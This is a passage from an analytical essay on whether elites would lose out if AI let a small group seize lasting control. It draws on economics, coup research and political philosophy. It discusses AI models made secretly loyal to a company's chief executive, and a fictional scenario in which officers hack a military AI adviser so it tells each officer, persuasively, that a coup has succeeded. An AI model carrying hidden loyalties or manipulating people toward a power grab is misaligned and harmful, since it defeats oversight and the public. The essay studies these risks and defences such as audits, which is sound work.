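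Owners could also lose their property without an open seizure. A share in a company is an entry in a register. To defend it, the owner has to know what she holds, notice when someone interferes with it and convince a court that her records are genuine. AI could make all of this harder by producing convincing forgeries of statements, news reports and recordings. A controlling shareholder with better AI than hers could issue new shares to his friends, sell the company's best assets cheaply to another firm he owns, or pay himself a huge salary in place of dividends. The law already forbids much of this, but someone has to discover it and sue, and the judge has to be able to understand what happened.

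This threatens passive investors more than it threatens founders who run their own companies. It also suggests that an investor's account balance could keep rising for years after she had lost any real ability to collect the money.

### Why property might stay secure

The best safeguard for property rights is that everyone with property has a reason to protect everyone else's. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, makes this case in *The case for AI property rights* to explain why AI systems that own property might leave humans' property alone. He asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion, even though they could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everybody else would then fear being next and would stop working and investing. He told the AXRP podcast that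 industrial output fell by 80 percent when the Bolsheviks seized Russia's industry after 1917.

The same reasoning applies to rich people. A magnate who owns data centres and thousands of acres would have reason to worry if the government took the hospitals, even if he had never met their owner.

In Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the podcast's host objected that those who produce something useful could take from those who produce nothing, without putting one another at risk. Assadi answered that progress will eventually make today's most capable AI systems useless too. Knowing this, they would not want a rule that allows taking from the useless, just as a worker who hopes to retire would not. By the same logic, owners of today's best data centres should hesitate to help dispossess owners of older ones.

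That reply is good as long as nobody knows who will be useful later, but it is much weaker if a ruler permanently controls the most capable AI. Assadi concedes that if only one agent matters, that agent has no practical reason not to steal everything. He thinks AI is fairly unlikely to improve itself so quickly that one system surpasses all of civilisation, and puts the chance of a rapid explosion in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. But a person could become dominant without such an explosion, for instance by gaining control of an automated army.

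A second defence is that law can outlast the balance of power that produced it. In the United States, someone with a six-figure salary gives up about 20 percent of it to support old people who could not force them to pay. Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, says that they pay because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. He also points out that the US government still governs Apple, though nobody writing American laws in 1780 imagined such a company.

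In a comment on Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit replies that workers' share of national income has hardly changed in more than a century, so the state has needed workers throughout. He can think of few or no groups that kept their political power after losing all their economic power.

But a group can keep its property after losing its power. Assadi mentions that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. That is encouraging for the hospital owner, but the British used the princes as local allies, so the case does not show what a ruler who needed no allies would have done.

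Alexander offers a third defence in his reply to *On Owning Galaxies*. He doubts that the head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself, because the safety staff, shareholders and government would all object. The head would need help from people already in business and government, many of them rich, who would want to keep money valuable. Alexander adds that nobody would have much time to design a new economic system. His argument is plausible if the ruling group has to include many such people, but it applies less well if most of them later become unnecessary.

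### Law and force

In both the capital argument and the argument that most elites would lose, AI could replace nearly everyone's work, and a few people could end up far above the rest of today's rich. The arguments differ on what happens when the machines' legal owner and the person who controls them want different things.

*On Owning Galaxies* imagines an AI company whose systems obey only its chief executive. The board tells him it has the legal right to remove him. If he leaves, the shareholders still own the company and will receive whatever its machines earn, but if he stays and no police force can remove him, their shares are worth only what he decides to pay on them.

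The argument that owners of capital would win as a class assumes that armies, police and AI systems will obey the law even when it goes against the people who control them. The argument that most elites would lose assumes that whoever controls force decides who owns things. Economics cannot settle this disagreement, because rates of return and Gini coefficients describe what owners would receive if the law were obeyed.

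Each argument might also be right for a time. Owners could do extremely well for twenty years, while courts still worked and rulers still needed them, and then lose their protection. Their success might even hasten that loss. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe taxes as an arrangement that the rich enforce on one another. If one of them cheats, the others' taxes pay for the legal system that punishes him. But they warn that in a world of self-replicating autonomous drones, the wealthiest might easily turn their resources into political power. An investor whose wealth had outgrown everyone else's could at some point stop needing the arrangement.

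Owners of capital could also keep their wealth without having much power. In one version of *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario that Alexander quotes, a committee controls the AI, the stock market soars and billionaires become trillionaires. These tycoons still remain "below the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

Trammell and Ho consider giving owners more than a legal claim by fitting each owner's machines with a device that lets her direct, shut down or even destroy them. This would give her some of the leverage that workers have when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly, and they propose it for citizens in general, not for the rich. The hospital owner could fit these devices to her own equipment. They would protect her from a ruler who needed her hospitals running the next morning, but not from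 one who could build new hospitals within a few months.

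## Whether the excluded would be worse off under a generous ruler

A ruler who could build new hospitals within a few months might still let the owner of the old ones keep them. The third premise is only that nothing would force him to share, and he might still choose to. If AI made him rich enough, he would hardly notice the expense.

### The price of generosity

Hadshar puts the world's annual output at about $110 trillion. In an economy 1,000 times as large, 0.1 percent of output would equal the world's current output, or roughly $13,000 a year for each person alive. Paying everyone $100,000 a year would take about 0.75 percent. Elites would cost even less, because there are so few of them. A ruler could give each of the 12,500 Americans counted earlier $100 million a year with about 0.001 percent of output.

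He would not have to be very kind to do this. Suppose every doubling of his own spending is worth the same to him, and every doubling of everyone else's is worth 1/1,000 as much. He would then give everyone else 1/1,001 of output, just under 0.1 percent, however large the economy is.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post, applies this reasoning to a small ruling group. Only a few members would have to commit to a permanent welfare payment for everyone to live well. If each member had weapons destructive enough to deter an attack, the others could not easily stop them. If each of ten rulers independently had a 30 percent chance of being generous enough, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one was.

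But a commenter on the post replied that people also have an urge "to lord it over others", which in many is much stronger than altruism. A very rich ruler could easily afford to be cruel, too. If each of the ten had a 5 percent chance of being cruel, the chance that at least one was would be about 40 percent, and a cruel ruler would have the same weapons for protection as a generous one.

Generosity also becomes cheap only after the economy has grown. At 30 percent growth a year, output would take about 26 years to reach 1,000 times today's level. With an economy ten times today's size, 0.1 percent of output would be only about $130 a person. The ruler would probably also feel least secure in the early years, when sharing cost the most.

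### Less reason to repress

Hadshar points out that autocrats repress people partly to protect their power. A ruler who was certain to stay in power forever would have no rational reason to censor critics or torture dissidents, though he might still do it out of spite or fanaticism. She finds neither this argument nor the one from abundance particularly compelling, but thinks both are plausible enough to weigh.

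The evidence from ordinary governments is mixed. *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (Ritter, 2014) used data on all states from 1990 to 2004 and found that leaders who were more secure in office were less likely to repress, but committed more severe violations when they did. A secure ruler might therefore leave most people alone and treat a few very badly. No leader in the data was nearly as secure as one with a robot army would be, so the pattern might not hold for such a ruler.

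Better information can also change whom a ruler represses. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that began with population databases and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Counties completed their systems at different times, so Xu could compare those that had them with those that did not yet. Surveillance led to more political prisoners, more spending on public security, and less spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods.

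Xu argues that officials who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people have to buy off the whole population. Once they can identify the opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) presents a game-theoretic model with a compatible conclusion: digital technology may strengthen an autocrat's control even though it also helps people organise against him.

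A generous ruler could still be dangerous to elites because he would already know who his former rivals were. He could give ordinary people a comfortable income and leave them in peace while keeping a defeated presidential candidate under house arrest. He would have no practical reason to do this if he were completely secure, but Stalin's purges suggest that some rulers never believe they are.

### Who would be in charge

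The most optimistic argument is that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that a ruler secure in power would act on that goodwill. Many of history's worst rulers had practical motives. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber, and Russian landowners exploited serfs because they lived off the serfs' labour. A ruler with AI would not need anyone's labour, and so would lack this motive for exploiting people.

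Other disasters came from bad information. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple the region's meat deliveries in a year. He did this partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which ruined production afterwards. Honest AI advisers could prevent such mistakes. A ruler who feared nobody and had decades to reflect on good advice might also become kinder.

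Nobody has ever held power that secure, so no historical case can directly refute this argument. But Leopold treated the Belgians, who could restrain him, far better than the Congolese, who could not. American settlers had little need for Native Americans' labour and drove them out to take their land. A ruler with AI might want the land under a hotel or a hospital for a data centre. He would also choose his own advisers, and could tell the AI to flatter him or share his ideology.

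The argument from average goodwill also depends on the ruler being fairly typical. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks people willing to seize power are more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). If one person in 100 is actively cruel, and cruel people are 20 times as likely as others to seize power successfully, about 17 percent of those who succeed will be cruel.

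Davidson adds that such people often behave badly because they gain from it. Someone who already ruled the world, with amazing technology and abundant resources, would have less to gain from mistreating others and might behave better than he did while gaining power. Revenge and sadism would remain as motives, and revenge is a particular problem for elites because a ruler's old enemies are likely to be other powerful people.

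Selection could also favor better rulers. Hadshar thinks it possible, but perhaps not likely, that a ruler would be unusually competent, or would have taken power reluctantly because others were racing to build unsafe AI. Much probably depends on how the ruler took power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes that many of the ways power becomes concentrated "have bad selection effects". A coup rewards ruthlessness and deceit more directly than building a successful company does, although a company founder may need some of both.

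### When goodwill lapses

A kind ruler can change his mind, and Hadshar expects him to be tempted whenever other people's interests become inconvenient.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a ruler turns against a particular group, such as former judges. If nothing can reverse his decision, the chance that he has turned against them reaches 39 percent after 50 years and 63 percent after 100. In a country where the leaders are just as likely to turn against the judges, but courts or voters have a 25 percent chance each year of ending the mistreatment, the judges would suffer it only about 4 percent of the time in the long run.

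AI might also preserve a dead ruler's values indefinitely. A kind ruler could use it to make his generosity permanent, perhaps through the kind of enforceable agreement discussed earlier. But he would have to want to limit himself, and a successor might inherit the means to reverse the commitment.

### A billionaire and a minister

Even if the ruler's goodwill never lapsed, people outside his circle could lose in different ways. Imagine a billionaire with $5 billion in a world whose total wealth is $500 trillion. The courts still protect his property, and nobody threatens him. His fortune grows tenfold, to $50 billion, but total wealth grows 10,000-fold, so his share falls a thousandfold, from one part in 100,000 to one part in 100 million.

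He can buy ten times as much of anything that factories can produce. But his $50 million house is on a stretch of coast where nobody can build another. If its price rises in line with total wealth, it will be worth $500 billion, ten times the rest of his fortune. He can go on living there, but he couldn't afford to buy it at that price. He would also struggle to finance a political campaign, because others could easily outspend him. These losses hardly matter to him if he cares only about comfort.

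Suppose the ruler gives a former finance minister a villa with a large staff, and new medicine should keep her healthy until she is 120. Her living standard is higher than it was in office, but she cannot vote, publish an article or sue anyone, and the ruler can take back the villa whenever he likes. She has lost her political say, her legal protection and, since she owns nothing, any share of wealth.

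Now suppose she has a contract for the same villa and staff that an independent court will enforce. Her daily life does not change. Most people would probably still prefer the contract, if only because it makes eviction less likely. But suppose the ruler is so reliably kind that he would never evict her. Anyone who still thinks the contract is worth having must believe that she has lost something other than comfort or safety.

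### Living under a kind master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means "not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other". He contrasts this with Isaiah Berlin's view that people are free when nobody interferes with their choices, which Berlin compared to having open doors. Pettit objects that if a doorkeeper could shut any of those doors, someone who walks through an open one still depends on the doorkeeper's permission.

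The idea of freedom as non-domination comes from a tradition that goes back to the Roman republic. Its standard example is a slave with a kind master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that the slave may learn to read his master's moods and so avoid punishment more often. If freedom is non-interference, this makes him freer, which many people find hard to accept. Non-domination requires reducing the master's power over the slave, and improving the master's character would not be enough.

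In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit gave Yascha Mounk a political example. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, an unpopular tax on the American colonies, but declared that it still had the right to tax them. The colonists were treated more kindly but still had a boss. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The finance minister would fail this test whenever she dined with the ruler, even if he let her publish whatever she liked.

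One objection to Pettit's view is that "dependence on a ruler's goodwill" is just a more obscure name for the risk of interference. If so, a minister loses nothing when the ruler will certainly never harm her. Pettit disagrees, because two people can be equally safe while only one of them depends on somebody's good nature.

A second objection is that welfare is what counts. Hadshar notes that on some philosophical views, political power matters only because it helps to prevent tyranny. On those views, people would no longer need it if a benevolent dictator could permanently guarantee everyone a good life. Even those who value non-domination for its own sake can treat it as one good among several, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests. Someone could reasonably accept a master in return for 40 more years of healthy life, especially if the medicine that made this possible would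 otherwise arrive later.

If non-domination is the measure, everyone outside the ruling circle loses, however the ruler behaves. This makes it easy to show that most elites would lose, but not how badly. The measure also doesn't count every loss of power as a loss of freedom. Pettit told Mounk that American employers who can fire workers at will have a dominating power over them. On Pettit's account, an executive who lost that power would be no less free, but he would be less free if a ruler gained similar power over him.

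### Elite and ordinary losses

Under a generous ruler, elites would probably lose more than ordinary people. A payment of $13,000 a year would be about twelve times the income of someone living on $3 a day, but less than a twentieth of a four-star officer's salary. Paying everyone the officer's salary would take about 2.2 percent of the enlarged economy's output. But if the hospital owner earned 4 percent a year on her $4.4 billion, paying everyone that much would take 13 times the whole output. New technology might let even a small payment buy much more than it would today, but she would need special treatment to keep her relative position.

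Special treatment could not replace everything an excluded member of the elite had lost. Political power and public honour are partly positional goods, meaning some people can have a lot of them only if others have less. A ruler could build a million villas but could not give a million people top political positions. The argument that generosity would cost a ruler little is therefore weakest for the goods many elites seem to value most.

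Ordinary people have less political influence to lose than elites. Hadshar reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Even in a democracy, a single vote rarely changes a result, whereas a senator or a large donor can sometimes change a law. Voters would still lose something important collectively, because elections give governments a reason to look after them. But a shop assistant whose income had tripled might not feel worse off in daily life.

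Elites would also attract more of the ruler's attention because he would know many of them personally. He might give a few of them extraordinary gifts and punish others over old quarrels. Ordinary people are unlikely to have offended him, so they would face less risk of such punishment.

If the ruler were not generous, ordinary people could instead fare worse than the hospital owner. She might have money abroad and could live for years by selling what she owned. Many ordinary people have little or no savings, and if AI took their jobs and the ruler gave them nothing, they could lose their homes within months.

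## Why elites who stand to lose might fail to prevent it

Elites are in a much better position than ordinary people to stop anyone from taking control. Legislators can withhold money, judges can rule against a president, officers can refuse an unlawful order, and billionaires can pay for lawsuits and election campaigns. For now, rulers and AI companies need nearly all of them. If most elites would lose, we would naturally expect them to prevent it. Qureshi made this objection in the interview with Hadshar, and pointed out that people at AI companies behind the leader would lose too.

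Forethought offers a related reason for optimism. Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so leaders have to choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place under them. Even the most powerful have good reason to support safeguards, since somebody else might take over. If they can agree on safeguards now, they can keep one another in check later.

Someone who wanted power could try to remove the safeguards, but Forethought expects some of them to survive. For example, a government cannot change an AI company's terms of service on its own, and abolishing transparency rules would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. Many potential usurpers may also be opportunists who would act only if they happened to get an easy chance. Safeguards could prevent most attempts by denying them that chance, even if a determined person could dismantle the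 safeguards.

### A hundred magnates and five places

Whether this appeal to self-interest works depends on how people weigh a small chance of an enormous gain. Suppose there are 100 magnates, each with wealth of 1, and a would-be ruler plans to keep five of them in his circle. Those five will end up with 30 each and the other 95 with 0.1 each.

A magnate who has no idea which five the ruler will choose has a 5 percent chance of ending up with wealth of 30 and a 95 percent chance of ending up with 0.1, for an average of about 1.6. If he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average, he should support the takeover despite the veil of ignorance, and he should do so as long as his chance of being chosen is above about 3 percent.

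Most people are more cautious with their whole fortune. Suppose instead that the magnate has logarithmic utility, which means that he values every tenfold change equally. Rising from 1 to 30 is worth 1.48 tenfold steps to him (the base-10 logarithm of 30), and falling to 0.1 costs him one step. If p is his chance of getting in, he should accept only if:

1.48p − (1 − p) > 0

A magnate should back the takeover only if his chance of winning is more than about 40 percent. His true chance is 5 percent, which makes the gamble worth the same to him as a guaranteed 0.13, so all 100 magnates should oppose the takeover.

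But they will decide according to the odds they believe in. The following beliefs are invented:

| Believed chance of getting in | Magnates who believe it | Places they expect between them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 |
| 5% | 40 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 26 |

The magnates' estimates of their own chances of getting a place add up to 26, but the ruler intends to reward only five of them. The 30 who put their chances at 50 percent or more will support the takeover, and at least 25 of them will lose nine-tenths of their wealth.

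Real magnates might judge their chances better than this. But people who have made a fortune have usually beaten long odds at least once, which may lead them to expect to do it again, and the ruler benefits from encouraging them. He can privately tell each of the 30 that they are among the five, and because the plot is secret, they cannot easily check with one another. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi imagined him saying something like, "We're pals, we've done lots of business deals together."

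The veil of ignorance is also thinnest for the people whose support for safeguards matters most. The head of a leading AI company could most easily build safeguards into the systems, but he has much more reason than a hospital owner to think that he would be in the ruling circle. Hadshar observed in the interview that some companies already plan to be the first to develop human-level AI and then use it decisively, and that the United States is pursuing dominance in AI. They have these aims even though none of them can be sure of winning.

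Warning elites about the danger could make it worse. Hadshar notes in her profile that if everyone believes everyone else is trying to consolidate power, some may try to seize it first. A magnate who learns that only five people will end up with power might campaign for safeguards, or he might work harder to become one of the five.

### Joining the side that seems to be winning

The magnate in the example could keep what he had by refusing. In a real takeover, refusing might not protect him, because the takeover could succeed without him.

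Singh's *Seizing Power* studies 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game because a soldier who picks the losing side may go to prison or die. He defines such games as situations where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

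This account differs from the idea that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. It explains why coups usually involve little bloodshed. Officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their men to a lost cause. It also explains why plotters so often begin by capturing the main radio station. They want every officer to hear that nearly the whole army has joined them and that any resistance is minor. According to Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact". The claim may be a bluff at first, but it becomes true if enough officers believe it.

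High rank helps coup plotters, because a general's announcement is more convincing than a sergeant's, but it does not guarantee success. All the high-level officers supported the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, and it collapsed within three days.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that Singh puts too much weight on information. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a major newspaper, and still failed. Singh's theory can partly explain this, because it also requires the plotters' message to be convincing. Hugo Chávez's attempted coup in Venezuela had wide support but failed, in Singh's view, because the message was garbled. A 1967 coup attempt in Ghana is harder for him to explain. The plotters caused enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but mid-level officers loyal to the government then arrested them.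 Some people will evidently resist without waiting to see who is winning, and a country with many such people is harder to take over.

The same analysis applies to the magnate's choice. Suppose he would lose 99 percent of his wealth to the new ruler if he openly opposed a takeover that succeeded, and 90 percent if he supported one that failed.

| | Takeover succeeds | Takeover fails |
|---|---|---|
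| He supports it | 5% chance of 30, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 |
| He stays out of it | 0.1 | 1 |
| He opposes it openly | 0.01 | 1 |

If he still values every tenfold change equally and has to choose a side, he should support the takeover once he thinks it has more than about a 47 percent chance of success, even though he knows his own chance of a place is only 5 percent. All 100 magnates would be better off if they all opposed it, but each has reason to give in if he expects the others to.

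An elite who can stay out of a takeover should do so unless he is about 89 percent sure it will succeed, in which case he should join. Openly opposing it benefits him only if his own opposition could change the result. The case in which elites can stay out is probably the more realistic one, and it is hardly reassuring, because a ruler with a small loyal force may need only inaction from most elites.

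AI could make it easier to create the impression that a coup has already succeeded. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, most of a country's military relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack into it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already complete. A radio broadcast gives every officer the same message, which sceptics can discuss with their colleagues, but an AI adviser could give each officer the reasons he was most likely to believe.

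The theory also suggests how elites could succeed. If every general expects the others to refuse an illegal order, refusing is fairly safe. A public agreement that no small group should take power could help, even if no court could enforce it, because it would change what people expected of one another. Giving legislators, judges and journalists access to the best AI systems, as Hadshar proposes, would also help by making a bluff easier to expose.

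### Waiting for someone else to act

The abstract of *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) calls dictators "notoriously untrustworthy allies" and points out that some ruling coalitions are strong enough to push back when a dictator turns on them. Many strong elites have not done so in time. In Indonesia, Suharto gradually turned the army from an equal partner into an instrument of his presidency. In Russia, Vladimir Putin at first faced powerful oligarchs, security chiefs and officials from Boris Yeltsin's government, but neutralised them over several years.

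One reason elites might fail is that they are divided. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, challenges the assumption that elites can more easily check a dictator who shares more power with them. Even when he shares a great deal, members of the regime can lose their influence over him if they are not cohesive.

Elites who agree with one another may still fail to stop a ruler, because everyone benefits when someone stops him but only those who act take the risk. Suppose that the directors of an AI company have all seen evidence that its models are secretly loyal to the chief executive. Any one of them could stop him by going public. Each director keeps 1 if he is stopped and falls to 0.1 if he is not, so stopping him is worth 0.9 to each. A director who goes public would lose 0.2 through legal trouble and lost friends.

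Having more people who could stop the chief executive makes it more likely that none of them will. A sole director who knew would speak up, since 0.9 is more than 0.2. If several directors know, each would rather another spoke up. A director has no reason to prefer speaking up to staying silent when there is a 22 percent chance that nobody else will speak up, because 22 percent of 0.9 is 0.2. With two directors, that is the chance if each stays silent 22 percent of the time, so both stay silent only about 5 percent of the time. With 100 directors, there has to be a 22 percent chance that the other 99 all stay silent, so the chance that nobody speaks up is also nearly 22 percent.

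Coup attempts in autocracies since 1946 fit this reasoning. Officers made fewer attempts to replace the leader where the ruling party was stronger, and party officials made fewer where the military was stronger. Party officials made more attempts in countries whose armies relied heavily on armoured vehicles, which are slow and make a coup riskier for officers. This is consistent with party officials acting when they could not count on the army to do it. But distrust might explain part of the pattern, since officers may hold back, fearing that a strong party would side with the leader.

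A person who resists alone is also easy to punish. *Elite collective agency and the state* (Ertürk 2019) argues that a state's threats are credible only if it can carry them out, and that elites can make that harder by acting together. If one magnate in 100 refuses to pay a bribe, the ruler can ruin him as an example. If all 100 refuse, the ruler would need enough investigators, prosecutors and managers to take over 100 business empires at once, and the economy might collapse in the meantime. Loyal AI systems could do all of those jobs. Elites would then no longer be protected by their numbers, so they would have to coordinate before the ruler had such systems.

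### Losses that are hard to see

Elites can coordinate most easily when they all see the same emergency, such as tanks in the capital. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that research on personalist rule should look beyond one-man autocracies and study how individual leaders gradually concentrate authority, including in democracies. Observers who ask only whether a country is still a democracy can miss important changes in how its leader exercises power.

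A senator might lose 5 percent of her remaining influence when the president's office gets an AI system that Congress cannot use, and another 5 percent when an agency automates its legal staff. No single loss is worth a constitutional crisis. But after 20 such losses, she has only about 36 percent of her original influence and is in a worse position to fight the next one.

Hadshar expects poor information to make it harder for elites to prevent power concentration. They may struggle to find out who has the best models or the most computing power, or what powerful people have agreed in private. Elites who hear about a suspicious deal would have to decide whether it was ordinary corruption or the start of a permanent loss of power. If they get advice from AI systems made by the companies they are worried about, the advice may be biased in those companies' favour. Someone seeking power could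 also use AI to lobby each member of Congress individually, with offers of money and help with re-election.

Elites will also have other worries. Hadshar mentions war, unemployment and disputes over the rights of AI systems, any of which could seem more urgent. She also points out that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be bad for elites too, yet they are divided about AI safety and many ignore it. But she accepts that if the danger were obvious and nothing else seemed more pressing, people would "fight tooth and nail".

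Elites might also act too late. Hadshar worries that armed forces may adopt AI very slowly for years and then very quickly, without ever learning to vet it properly. If the slow period convinces generals and legislators that they have plenty of time, they may still be deliberating when adoption speeds up.

### Billionaires' proposals for sharing the gains

By 2026 some of the richest people in technology were proposing ways to share the gains from AI. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that Elon Musk called for a "universal high income" paid by the federal government. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had long supported a universal basic income but now favoured giving everyone a share of AI computing power. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour, and its foundation later committed $250 million to help workers and communities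 cope with disruption. Jeff Bezos wanted the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax, but said doubling his own taxes would not help a teacher in Queens.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that it was in billionaires' own interest to back heavier taxation of AI fortunes, because otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, endorsed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of California's billionaires, but he was running for governor as a progressive and had votes to gain.

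These proposals show that some very rich people take the public's anger seriously, which fits the premise that the powerful share when they have something to fear. They give much less evidence about whether the rich fear one another. A wealth fund or a monthly cheque would not change who controls the AI. Altman's idea comes closest to spreading power, but whoever ran the data centres could still cut people off. Most of these men also lead AI companies or own large stakes in them, so they have better reason than a hotel owner or an admiral to expect to be among the winners.

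### Rules against helping power grabs

In its April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought noted that the rules governing AI systems were not designed to prevent such coups. It recommended that companies train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, under which they should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

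This is some evidence that people close to the technology will accept limits on themselves before anyone forces them to. It would be stronger if the limits were harder to undo. Forethought points out that internal company policies are easier to establish than laws but also easier to remove, and a company that trains a model to refuse can train the next one to comply. Anthropic also gives up very little by having the rule while nobody there is trying to seize power, and the rule reassures customers. Its executives might therefore have approved it whether they sincerely opposed power grabs or only wanted a good reputation.

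### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an AI safety accord that calls for technical controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and leaves room for later legislation.

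The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their safety controls and aim to convene an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

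Outside auditors could help prevent a takeover. If they had full access to a company's models and training data, they might find that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive. But none of the published deadlines mentions hidden loyalties, and none limits what the government may do with AI. The companies will also hire their own auditors.

The companies may have signed the accord because they were worried about their models, hoped to avoid stricter laws, or did not want to offend a president who had recently forced one of them to withdraw its best products. The choice of parties is more informative than the companies' motives, because a head of state and the leaders of AI companies are the two groups most likely to end up inside a ruling circle. The accord did not require agreement from Congress, the courts or the other 980 or so billionaires.

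### Support for and resistance to central control

Some American elites have supported centralising AI. Forethought noted in 2025 that a congressional commission was among those calling for a Manhattan Project for AI. Members of Congress would probably lose influence if such a project succeeded under a president's control. The project's supporters were mainly thinking about competition with China, which shows how a legislature could help to concentrate power without wanting to.

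The clearest act of resistance came from Anthropic, which in February 2026 refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Within days, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

Anthropic accepted a serious commercial risk, so its refusal is better evidence of conviction than a policy paper would be. The episode also shows how vulnerable a single company is when the government can turn to a competitor. But a company can resist the government without resisting concentration, since a chief executive who denies a president the use of his AI still controls it himself. Hadshar warns that stronger government oversight could make it harder for companies to seize power and easier for officials to do so.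 Weaker oversight could have the opposite effect.
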